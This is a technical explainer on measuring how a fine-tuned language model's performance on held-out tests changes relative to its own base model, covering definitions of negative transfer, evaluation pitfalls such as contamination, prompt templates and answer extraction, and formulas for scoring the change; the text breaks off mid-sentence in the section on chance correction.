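# Measuring how well a fine-tuned model generalises compared with its base model

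## What the comparison measures and what negative transfer means

Fine-tuning is further training of a machine-learning model on a smaller, chosen set of data, usually to make the model better at one kind of task. It usually affects performance on other tasks too. After fine-tuning on English mathematics problems, a language model may become better or worse at translating, writing code, and solving mathematics problems in Swahili. To measure these effects, researchers compare the model's results on the same tests before and after fine-tuning. They usually call an improvement outside the training data positive transfer and a decline negative transfer.

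A large language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining as the stage in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, to give it a broad base of information. Post-training follows, takes less computing, and includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, developers give the model example answers and adjust the weights to make it more likely to reproduce them. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them (for a mathematics problem, often just by checking the final answer), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

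The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "base model" only for a model that has only been pretrained. But fine-tuning often starts from a model that already follows instructions, so here "base model" means the exact checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from which the fine-tuning started.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and accuracy is the percentage of questions that the model gets right. A held-out test is any benchmark, task or language that the fine-tuning data did not cover. Researchers also call such tests "out-of-distribution", meaning outside the distribution of the fine-tuning data. The term can mislead newcomers because the pretraining data may still have included plenty of the same material, such as Swahili or chemistry.

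### Why the model's own base is the yardstick

Suppose a model fine-tuned on mathematics scores 60% on a science test and a rival model scores 50%. This comparison helps someone choose between the two, but it gives almost no evidence of how the mathematics training affected science performance, because the models probably differed before any fine-tuning.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that gains tended to transfer to other fields better in models trained with RL than in those trained with SFT. Because the models also varied in size, architecture and training data, the researchers ran a controlled study. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems, one with SFT on worked solutions from a larger model and the other with RL on the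 correctness of its own final answers. Scores on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 60.4% to 85.0% with SFT and to 87.8% with RL. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the base model scored 69.2%, the RL copy 70.0% and the SFT copy 42.3%.

Both copies began as the same model, so the 26.9-point fall came from the SFT run rather than from a weaker starting point. The subtraction measures the combined effect of the data, the training method, the number of steps and the style of the example answers. Separating those effects takes more experiments. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly warn against reading the gains from their RL runs as pure gains in reasoning, because the reward covered answer format and language as well as correctness.

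It may seem odd that mathematics training should touch instruction-following at all. A common picture has fine-tuning as a thin layer on top of an intact original. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects that picture on the ground that SFT and RL from human feedback update the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge and skills. There is no sealed compartment for the new task. In line with this, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one task generally lowered performance on a very different one, relative to the pretrained model. (Why particular losses happen is a separate matter, which "Finding out why a score is negative" takes up.)

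### Three questions behind the word "transfer"

People who ask whether fine-tuning "transfers" may want to know any of these things:

- Did the score on the held-out test rise or fall?
- How large is the held-out change beside the gain on the trained task?
- How well does the model do in one language compared with another?

These questions sound alike, and a paper can switch between them within a paragraph, but they can have opposite answers. In the following example, three invented models are each fine-tuned on English mathematics and tested on mathematics in English and in Swahili. All figures are percentages correct except the ratio, which is the relative gain in Swahili divided by the relative gain in English. A relative gain is the change in percentage points divided by the base model's score.

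| Model | English, before → after | Swahili, before → after | Change in Swahili (points) | Ratio of relative gains | English lead after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 → 80 | 20 → 28 | +8 | 0.4 | 52 |
| B | 40 → 44 | 20 → 23 | +3 | 1.5 | 21 |
| C | 80 → 84 | 80 → 76 | −4 | −1.0 | 8 |

Model A gained the most in Swahili, but most of its gain in English did not transfer. Model B has the best ratio only because it learned so little in English, and someone who needs Swahili mathematics would still prefer A to B. Model C got worse in Swahili, but it started so far ahead that it is still much the best of the three at Swahili mathematics and has the smallest gap between the languages. Judged only by scores after fine-tuning, C would look the most successful.

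Unlike the other measures, the gap between languages can be computed from the fine-tuned model alone. Computed that way, it mostly reflects what the model was like before fine-tuning. It is evidence about fine-tuning only when the gaps before and after are compared.

Real results come apart in the same way. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions, on 1,000 English mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with RL. They then tested it on MATH500 in English and in ten other languages. The averages were as follows (the gaps follow by subtraction):

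| Model | English | Ten other languages | English lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74.80 | 48.52 | 26.28 |
| After SFT | 76.80 | 48.20 | 28.60 |
| After RL | 79.20 | 51.74 | 27.46 |

After RL, the other languages rose by 3.22 points, so the held-out change was positive. Their relative gain was slightly larger than English's, 6.6% against 5.9%, but English started higher and gained 4.40 points, so its lead widened by more than a point. RL training on English therefore helped the other languages but left them further behind English in points. The SFT result is less clear. The other languages' average fell by only 0.32 points, so I would not conclude much from it, and the gap widened by 2.32 points mostly because English improved.

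In the same paper, Yang and colleagues gave identical English-only RL training to three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: one straight from pretraining, one already trained to follow instructions, and one specialised in mathematics. They measured accuracy across eleven languages and four benchmarks, along with the Multilingual Transferability Index (MTI), a ratio of relative gains like the one in the invented table. The two measures ranked the versions in opposite orders. The instruction-following version had the highest accuracy (23.51%) and the lowest MTI (1.23), while the mathematics version had the lowest accuracy (19.37%) and the highest MTI (2.12). The instruction-following version is therefore the best choice for multilingual accuracy, and the mathematics version for spreading English gains efficiently to other languages. "Dividing the gain elsewhere by the gain on the trained task" covers such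 ratios, including the Transferability Index (TI), the equivalent for tasks.

### How the meaning of negative transfer shifted

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace the idea of transfer to educational psychology, where researchers wanted to help people learn new tasks. They date the first machine-learning study of negative transfer to 2005. In that machine-learning tradition, developers had little labelled data for the task they cared about (the target) and plenty for a related one (the source). They hoped that adding the source data would improve performance on the target task, and negative transfer meant that it made performance worse.

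But hurt compared with what? Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, complained that the usual description left this open, and supplied a definition. Write $A(S,T)$ for the model that a training algorithm $A$ produces from source data $S$ and target data $T$, and $A(\emptyset,T)$ for what the same algorithm produces from the target data alone. Let $R$ be the expected error on the target task. The negative transfer gap is

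$$\text{NTG} = R\big(A(S,T)\big) - R\big(A(\emptyset,T)\big)$$

and negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive. (The sign takes some getting used to: $R$ counts errors, so a positive number is bad news.) Wang and colleagues insisted on the same algorithm on both sides. If the comparison were with the best possible method for the target data, a worse result might come from the difference between methods and have nothing to do with the source data. This is the same reasoning that later led people to compare a fine-tuned model with its own base.

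The baseline is different, though. Wang and colleagues compare against a model trained only on target data. They point out that without labelled target data this model is weak and close to random, so negative transfer by their definition is unlikely. A language model fine-tuned on English and tested on Swahili, with no Swahili fine-tuning data, could therefore hardly show negative transfer by that definition, but it could easily do so when compared with the untuned language model, which may already be decent at Swahili.

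The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the untuned model scores 50% on a target task, training on the target data alone raises its score to 75%, and training on source and target data together raises it to 70%. Under the older definition, this is negative transfer because adding the source data lowered the score by five points, even though the score is still 20 points higher than the untuned model's.

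*Transferability in Deep Learning*, a 2022 survey, uses an intermediate version of the comparison. It compares a model that was pretrained and then adapted to the target with one trained from scratch on the target, which tests the effect of pretraining. In current language-model usage, the baseline is already pretrained, so the comparison tests the effect of fine-tuning instead.

Recent papers mostly use the base model as their zero point. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, use a "generalization score" that is 0.0 for the base model by definition, and they describe scores below zero as negative transfer. Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, fine-tuned seven models, each time on one task in one language, and measured the change in percentage points from the model's own baseline on every other combination of task and language.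 They excluded the combination used for training so that improvement on it would not count as transfer. The average change was +1.63 points on the same task in other languages and −1.57 points on other tasks in the same language.

Nair and Tao (2026), in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, define negative transfer more broadly, as a drop in performance on "a target task or general benchmarks" after fine-tuning, which includes the trained task. For example, one of their small models, SmolLM2-360M, fell from 11.50% to 9.20% on OrcaMath after full fine-tuning on OrcaMath problems. It seems clearer to separate this kind of failure from losses on other tasks, because the remedies may differ.

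From here on, negative transfer means that a fine-tuned model does worse on a held-out test than its base model. Some researchers in transfer learning still use the older meaning, so it helps to check the baseline before interpreting a claim of negative transfer.

### Forgetting, and transfer backwards and forwards

A neighbouring field, continual learning, studies models that learn one task after another, and it has its own vocabulary for much the same worry. The standard measures come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They test the model on all $T$ tasks each time it finishes learning one, and put the results in a matrix $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. (This $R$ counts correct answers, unlike the error $R$ above.) An invented example with three tasks:

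| After training on | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 30 | 25 |
| Task 2 | 94 | 85 | 40 |
| Task 3 | 70 | 83 | 81 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. It compares the bottom row with the diagonal, where each task stood just after the model learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

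In the example, task 1 fell from 90 to 70 and task 2 from 85 to 83, so backward transfer is (−20 − 2)/2 = −11 points. Forward transfer runs the other way. It asks how well the model does on a task just before training on it, compared with the accuracy $\bar{b}_i$ of a randomly initialised network:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - \bar{b}_i\right)$$

With a random accuracy of 10% on each task, that gives (20 + 30)/2 = +25 points.

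Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "catastrophic forgetting" to mean large negative backward transfer. They trained a plain network on 20 tasks in sequence, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Backward transfer was −8 points with one pass through the data per task and −40 with five. Others measure forgetting as the drop from the model's highest accuracy on a task. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses both this measure and backward transfer. By this measure, the model in the example has lost 13 points on average, because its accuracy on task 1 had risen to 94 before it fell.

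Testing a language model before and after fine-tuning gives a matrix with two rows, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. The matrix has no diagonal, which would hold the score on each task just after the model learned it. Pretraining mixes everything together, so there is no point at which the model has just learned French or chemistry and can be tested on it. It is also usually impossible to say whether a held-out task is an earlier task, which the model might forget, or a new one. A fall in the held-out score is therefore better described as negative transfer, a term that doesn't imply a cause. Measuring forgetting in the narrower, question-by-question sense requires the individual answers as well as the two averages, and "Scoring the change on a single test" shows how to count it.

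## Choosing the base model, the held-out tests and the prompts

Before running either model, evaluators have to choose which checkpoint to use as the base model, which tests to treat as held out, and how to prompt the models and interpret their answers. Any of these choices can shift the measured change in score by several points, sometimes by tens of points, and some can reverse its sign.

### Which checkpoint counts as "before"

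Developers often release both a raw, pretrained-only version of a model and an instruction-tuned one, and the gains from fine-tuning look very different depending on which one is used as the starting point. *Parallel Scaling Law* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study of English-only RL described above, reports separate scores on each benchmark for the raw and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. All scores are averages over eleven languages. GPQA-Diamond, one of the benchmarks, is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

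| Starting checkpoint | MATH500, before → after | Change (points) | GPQA-Diamond, before → after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 26.55 → 52.16 | +25.61 | 19.79 → 27.18 | +7.39 |
| Instruction-tuned | 50.91 → 54.24 | +3.33 | 29.71 → 28.47 | −1.24 |

The raw model gained almost eight times as many points on MATH500 as the instruction-tuned model but still finished with a lower score. Its score after RL was 1.25 points above the instruction-tuned model's starting score, so much of its gain probably repeats what Alibaba's own instruction tuning had already achieved. Starting from a raw model makes sense for studying what RL can do by itself, because no earlier post-training affects the result. The second row is more relevant to anyone who plans to fine-tune an instruction-tuned model, because the gain there is much smaller than the raw model's 25 points.

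The worst mistake is to mix the rows. Suppose someone compares the RL-trained instruction-tuned model with the raw one. The MATH500 gain becomes 27.69 points, of which Alibaba's instruction tuning supplied 24.36. On GPQA-Diamond the comparison yields a gain of 8.68 points from an RL run that left the score flat or slightly lower. (The paper's language-by-language changes imply a fall of only about 0.1 points, so "flat" is the safer description.)

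It is easy to choose the wrong base model because a model's ancestry can run several generations deep. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, list the parents of 21 open reasoning models. DeepScaleR, for example, started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek had made by SFT from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Alibaba had in turn specialised that model for mathematics from a general one. Comparing DeepScaleR with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would attribute the effects of DeepSeek's SFT to DeepScaleR's RL. The parent can also change with size within one family. DeepSeek built its 7B distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its 14B one on the general Qwen2.5-14B. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, looked for RL models that came straight from a named public base, with no SFT in between, and found that 12 of 22 candidates did not qualify.

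### How far the tests should lie from the training data

A held-out test can differ from the fine-tuning data in task, in language or in both. The RL run on the instruction-tuned Qwen model shows why it is worth testing all three. The table sets its MATH500 gains, given earlier, beside its changes on GPQA-Diamond (all in points):

| Test | English | Average of ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (trained task) | +4.40 | +3.22 |
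| GPQA-Diamond (another task) | −3.54 | +0.20 |

The same run could lead one paper to report that RL transfers, if it tested mathematics in other languages, and another to report that RL does harm, if it tested English science. The loss on English science is only seven questions out of 198, with one sampled answer per question, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the averages that Dymkiewicz and colleagues found tend in the same direction.

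Distance from the training data also varies within each cell. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which are much harder than most of MATH500, the same run gained 1.35 points in the ten other languages on the 2024 exam and 0.58 on the 2025 one. A benchmark's own test split, the questions its makers set aside from the training questions, is closest to the training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that RL on a benchmark's training split did nearly as well as RL directly on its test split. This suggests that a good score on the test split confirms that training worked but gives little evidence about performance on less similar questions.

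Very distant tests may not show a real change if both models score near zero or near the level of guessing.

What pretraining covered also affects how much a model can improve on a held-out test. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL expanded the set of problems a model could solve within 128 attempts each only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the RL problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Two held-out tests that are equally far from the fine-tuning data can therefore leave very different amounts of room for improvement.

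### When the base model has already seen the test

Sometimes the pretraining data includes the held-out test's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving each model the first 60% of a question. They checked whether the model could write the rest word for word and whether its continuation contained the right answer.

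| Model | MATH500: rest reproduced exactly | MATH500: right answer | LiveMathBench: rest reproduced exactly | LiveMathBench: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench questions came from a May 2025 release, newer than the Qwen2.5 models. A model that can complete half of the truncated MATH500 questions has probably memorised them. Results on other tests fell between those for MATH500 and LiveMathBench. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the truncated AIME questions from 2024 and none from 2025.

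Contamination can make the gain from fine-tuning look smaller or larger than it is. Memorised answers raise the base model's score, which leaves less room for improvement. But if the base model has memorised an answer and fails to give it in the expected format, almost any training that fixes the format will raise the score, and the gain will look like learning.

Wu and colleagues have evidence for this second effect. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin flip, and its MATH500 accuracy still rose noticeably. The same training did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. They then generated new arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, which no pretraining corpus could have contained, and trained on those with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and inverted rewards made it much worse.

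Wu and colleagues attribute score gains from random rewards to a safeguard in the RL algorithm, which stops pushing once an update has moved the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) by more than 20% of its old value. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the safeguard doesn't limit increases, and random updates tend to push the probability up. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and stays near where it was. Memorised answers consist mostly of tokens that are already very likely, so random rewards strengthen them.

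The arithmetic test is clean, but it is also a much narrower task than MATH500, and Wu and colleagues had to reward closeness to the right number because exact answers were so rare. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B and no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo models, which fits the contamination explanation. The MinervaMath results fit less well. The paper names MinervaMath, along with MATH500, as showing the most dramatic shifts under spurious rewards, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of truncated MinervaMath questions. Either the truncation test misses some kinds of contamination or something besides memorisation caused the shift.

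Many of the published transfer results, including the Qwen3 comparison by Huan and colleagues, rely on MATH500 to measure the gain on the trained task, so they have this problem too. The simplest remedy is to use a test newer than the base model. Using freshly generated questions or repeating the comparison with a second model family also works. The truncation check needs no training and little computing, so it is worth running routinely.

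### How the prompt sets the base score

Developers train instruction-tuned models on text in a fixed wrapper, called a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. A raw model may never have been trained on this wrapper, so the evaluator has to choose a template or use none. Yang and colleagues tried three options on the raw Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its score on the English MATH500 varied by almost 19 points between them. A model that other researchers trained from it with RL and released publicly in SimpleRL-Zoo scored 80.4%.

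| Presentation to the base model | Base score (%) | Gain to 80.4% (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's instruction template | 56.6 | 23.8 | 42% |
| Qwen's mathematics template | 43.4 | 37.0 | 85% |
| No template | 37.8 | 42.6 | 113% |

The weights are the same in every row, but the relative gain in the last row is more than two and a half times that in the first. In Swahili the base model scored 4.2%, 2.2% and 0.0%, so the relative gain with no template is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

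The problem is easy to put in symbols. Let $L_{\text{base}}$ be the points that the base model loses for reasons of presentation, such as an answer in the wrong place, and $L_{\text{tuned}}$ the same for the fine-tuned model. Then

$$\text{measured change} = \text{real change} + L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{tuned}}$$

Fine-tuning usually drills the model in one way of asking and answering. If the test uses the same way, $L_{\text{tuned}}$ is close to zero and whatever the base model loses gets added to the gain. (The opposite case, in which fine-tuning ruins the format, belongs to "Finding out why a score is negative".)

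Yang and colleagues sensibly chose the instruction template because it gave the highest scores, but it may not always be best. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowered the MATH500 scores of raw Qwen2.5 models, and that much of the apparent RL gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the score it had already reached without a template. The two teams used different instructions, sampling settings and answer lengths, any of which might explain the disagreement. These results are a reason to try several prompt formats on every base model.

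Scores below the level of guessing are a useful warning. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so guessing should get about 25%. In Japanese, the raw Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 0.51%, which is one question out of 198. Lack of knowledge can't explain a score that low. More likely, most of its answers were missing or unreadable. The SimpleRL-Zoo model got 16.67%, about 33 times as high but still below the level of guessing.

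**Worked examples and stop sequences.** Few-shot prompting puts a few solved questions before the real one so that the model can copy the pattern. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, gave raw models such examples solely to teach them the answer format. Without examples, the code-specialised models they tested might answer a question about the US president and then continue with code, sometimes with further answers inside it. Raw models also tend to finish one question and then invent another. Harmon and colleagues therefore set stop sequences, which are strings that end the generation when the model produces them. Without these, a program that marks the last answer in the output may mark the answer to a question the model invented.

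**Answer extraction.** Most evaluations use a small program to find the answer in the model's text. Lyu compared Qwen2.5-7B with its SimpleRL-Zoo successor on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and ran several such programs on the same stored outputs:

| What the program looks for | Gain from RL (points) |
|---|---|
| An answer inside a LaTeX box, the usual format in mathematics | +30.6 |
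| An explicitly stated answer, boxed or in the text (Lyu's own program) | +9.8 |
| A boxed answer first, then an option letter in the text | +1.0 |
| A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

In a comparison of four pairs of 7B models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the base models tended to write something like "The correct answer is B", while the models trained with RL on mathematics had learned to put the B in a box. The average gain was 22.5 points when the answers were scored with programs copied from public code, but 4.0 points with Lyu's program, which treats both styles alike. By this comparison, 82% of the gain came from format. A separate estimate, made by having language models read a sample of the answers, was 77%.

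On free-form mathematics problems, both models already boxed nearly every answer, and the box-only programs showed almost no format gain. In these models, the artefact therefore inflated the held-out gain but not the trained-task gain, which makes transfer look better than it was. However, Lyu chose to use box-only programs on these tests and did not rerun the evaluations behind any published score. On a 32B pair trained by a different recipe, the format share was only about 2%, with a very wide margin of error. I would take the 82% as proof that the problem can be large, but I would not reduce other people's reported gains by that share.

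**Token limits.** Evaluators cap the length of each response, and a model that hits the cap before giving a final answer scores zero. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL-trained models with their base models, all of which write long chains of reasoning. With caps of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the base models finished only 12–65% of their physics responses, and 82% of the change in score across physics and MATH500 came from changes in how often models finished. Yang then selected the problems on which RL had raised both the finishing rate and the score at the 4,000-token cap. At that cap, the base models scored 44% on these problems and the RL models scored 68%. With a cap of 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80%.

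A tight token cap can also lower the fine-tuned model's score. RL made Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B write longer answers, so with a cap of 2,000 tokens it finished 65% of them, compared with 98% for its base. Shan Yang's rule is to compare the models at or above the cap used in the RL run. When the cap was high enough, a gain usually remained. For the 16 recipes whose bases mostly finished within that cap, being right more often added about 3 points on physics, which was barely covered in most of the recipes' training.

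The two models can be compared using the same prompt or using the best prompt for each. Using the same prompt keeps everything fixed except the weights, but it favours whichever model was trained with that prompt. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the sampling temperature (how random the choice of each token is) separately for each model. It is probably best to report results both with a shared prompt and with each model's best prompt. If the gain is large with the training prompt but small with each model's best prompt, fine-tuning has mostly taught the model to handle the training prompt.

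### A cross-lingual gain that came from the answer format

In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) studied whether training on Arabic helps related languages most. They fine-tuned seven models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in six Arabic dialects. They then tested the models on three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and on Japanese, Korean and French, using the same 100 four-option questions from the Belebele benchmark in each language.

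They avoided answer extraction altogether by taking whichever of the digits 1 to 4 the model gave the highest probability. They also ran five of the untuned models a second time, letting them reason in writing before choosing. These are average accuracies over the six languages:

| Model | Base (%) | After Arabic fine-tuning (%) | Base, with written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3 | 78.8 | 86.3 |
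| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 75.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 87.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gained 33.5 points after fine-tuning. Its French score rose by 33 points, about as much as its average score in the Semitic languages. The base model scored even higher when it could reason before answering, so it could evidently read French already. Without these comparisons, the gain could be mistaken for strong cross-lingual transfer. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly taught models with low initial scores how to answer in this format, which they call task-format alignment.

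GPT-OSS-20B gained about 31 points on average in the Semitic languages and 13 in the others, but its Semitic scores had started much lower. In a regression over all 42 combinations of model and language, the base score alone explained 48% of the variation in gains, and after allowing for it, the Semitic languages gained 8.2 points less than the rest. That last figure is uncertain because two models supplied nearly all the large gains and each model's six results are hardly independent. Even so, the regression doesn't support the idea that related languages benefit more.

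Fine-tuning and reasoning also do not always affect scores in the same way. For Qwen3-8B in Maltese, reasoning raised the score by 16 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 2. Every prompt opened with an instruction in Arabic, even when the passage was in Korean, so learning to follow that instruction may explain part of the gain from fine-tuning.

Using a format learned in Arabic to answer in French is cross-lingual transfer in a sense, and it helps people who have to use that exact prompt. But it isn't evidence that the model became better at understanding French.

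### RL gains that shrank with better baselines

In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on RL for language models. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model well below the one published by its developer or a standardised evaluation. In several cases, the RL-trained model scored lower than its base model did when the base was properly measured. One of the seven was the original paper on spurious rewards, which reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. It gave the untuned model's score as about 49%, while other evaluations had found about 64%. That difference of about 15 points would account for most of the gain from random rewards.

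The essay compares numbers from different set-ups, which is a weakness. A more favourable set-up might have raised the RL-trained models' scores by 15 points as well, and the gains would then remain. To find out, someone has to run both models under the same conditions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for a range of models, using the same software and hardware and repeating the runs. RL on top of DeepSeek's distilled models brought little or no statistically significant improvement. Among the 1.5B models, the gains on the 2024 AIME were within the range of the base model's scores from run to run ("Telling a real loss from noise" explains how to judge such ranges). RL on the raw Qwen2.5-Math models brought larger gains, but the trained models often still scored below Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions. Gains from SFT held up well.

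Lyu describes a more drastic check by Wang and Heckel in 2026. They first used RL to briefly train every model, including the base models, on the test's format and style. The gap between the fine-tuned models and their base models then largely disappeared.

Most of these corrections concern mathematics, the trained task, where they can make transfer look better. If the true gain on the trained task is smaller than reported and the held-out gain stays the same, the held-out gain is a larger share of the trained gain. Underestimating the base model's scores on both tasks inflates both gains, and the effect on their ratio depends on which gain is inflated proportionally more.

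### Translated tests

Researchers usually test one skill in many languages by translating an English benchmark. Yang and colleagues, for example, used tests in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had translated every question into ten languages. Their paper gives no error rate for the translations.

Translation errors distort a before-and-after comparison less than a comparison between languages, because both models answer the same faulty questions. Suppose the base model can solve 40% of the sound questions and the fine-tuned model 50%, and that translation has made a fifth of the test unanswerable. The scores become 32% and 40%. Assuming the broken questions were originally no easier or harder than the rest, the point change shrinks from 10 to 8, while the relative gain stays at 25%. When comparing languages, though, if the Telugu version has more broken questions than the Spanish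 one, Telugu will show a smaller point change even if the model improved equally in both.

A strong model's score gives a rough floor for how much of a translated test is usable. Among the models Yang and colleagues tested, the best Telugu score on MATH500 was 53.6%, from a 32B model that scored 95.4% in English, so at least half of the Telugu questions seem to be answerable. A fluent speaker needs to read a sample, because it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the remaining gap comes from the translation and how much from the model's ability in Telugu.

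Even a perfectly translated question can depend on knowledge of the culture it came from. For example, an arithmetic problem about nickels and dimes, translated into Swahili, also tests knowledge of American coins. Both models face this difficulty, so it does not bias the comparison by itself. But fine-tuning on American textbook problems might teach the model about these coins, which would raise its Swahili score without improving its Swahili. Questions like this are worth scoring separately.

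Parallel tests, which contain the same questions in every language, can also leak test questions into training. A model fine-tuned on question 17 in Arabic has in effect already seen question 17 in Hebrew. Haj Ahmed and colleagues split their data by question number, so that no test question appeared in training in any language.

### Settings to hold fixed

- **Checkpoint:** the exact model from which the fine-tuning started, by full name and version.
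- **Questions:** the same items and the same translation for both models, with no training question among them in any language.
- **Prompt:** the template, the system message, the language of the instruction and the number of worked examples. Try several on the base model and publish all the scores.
- **Length:** one token limit, no lower than the one used in training, and the same stop sequences. Record how many answers each model left unfinished.
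- **Sampling:** the temperature and the number of answers per question.
- **Marking:** one extraction program for both models, then a second one on the same stored outputs. Record how often each program found an answer at all.
- **Machines:** the same software and hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one model's AIME score vary by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

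## Scoring the change on a single test

Once both models have taken the same test under the same conditions, there are at least five ways to express the difference between their scores as one number. Here $b$ is the base model's score and $t$ is the fine-tuned model's, both as proportions between 0 and 1, and $k$ is the number of options per question on a multiple-choice test. The last two columns apply each formula to a gain of five percentage points, once near the top of the scale and once near the bottom.

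| Score | Formula | 90% → 95% | 20% → 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point change | $t-b$ | +5 points | +5 points |
| Relative gain | $\frac{t-b}{b}$ | 5.6% | 25% |
| Share of remaining errors removed | $\frac{t-b}{1-b}$ | 50% | 6% |
| Change in log-odds | $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}-\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$ | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Chance-corrected change ($k=4$) | $\frac{k}{k-1}(t-b)$ | +6.7 points | +6.7 points |

All five formulas give the same sign whenever they are defined, so the choice between them can't turn a loss into a gain on a single test. It does affect how large the change looks and which of two scores seems to have improved more. A rise from 20% to 25% is larger than a rise from 90% to 95% by relative gain, but smaller by errors removed or log-odds.

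### What each formula is good for

A point change of +5 means five more right answers per hundred questions, whatever the starting score. That is usually what someone who plans to use the model needs to know, and it stays well defined when the base model scores zero. However, the same point change can mean very different things at different starting scores. Dymkiewicz and colleagues counted a fall of more than one point as harm. By that rule, a two-point fall is harm whether the score started at 94% or at 4%, but a model that falls from 4% to 2% has lost half its right answers. High starting scores also limit the possible gain, since a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points.

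Relative gain suits comparisons between tests of very different difficulty, so the ratios in "Dividing the gain elsewhere by the gain on the trained task" use it. It becomes unreliable when the base score is near zero, because a few lucky answers then change the denominator a lot, and it is undefined when the base score is zero.

The share of errors removed is often more relevant to someone who has to check and correct a model's output, because going from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the number of errors to correct. But the measure is unstable near 100%, where few errors remain and some of them may be mistakes in the answer key. It also exaggerates losses there. A model that falls from 98% to 90% makes five times as many errors, so it scores −400%, while its relative gain is −8%.

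The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Going from 90% to 95% raises them from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which roughly doubles them. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two odds is the change in log-odds, here 0.75. Log-odds are symmetric about 50%, so going from 5% to 10% also gives 0.75. This makes them useful when scores are spread over the whole range, although few readers have a feel for what 0.75 means. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so a common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both right and wrong answers before calculating.

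Chance correction matters on multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing still gets about one question in $k$ right. It rescales the score so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one:

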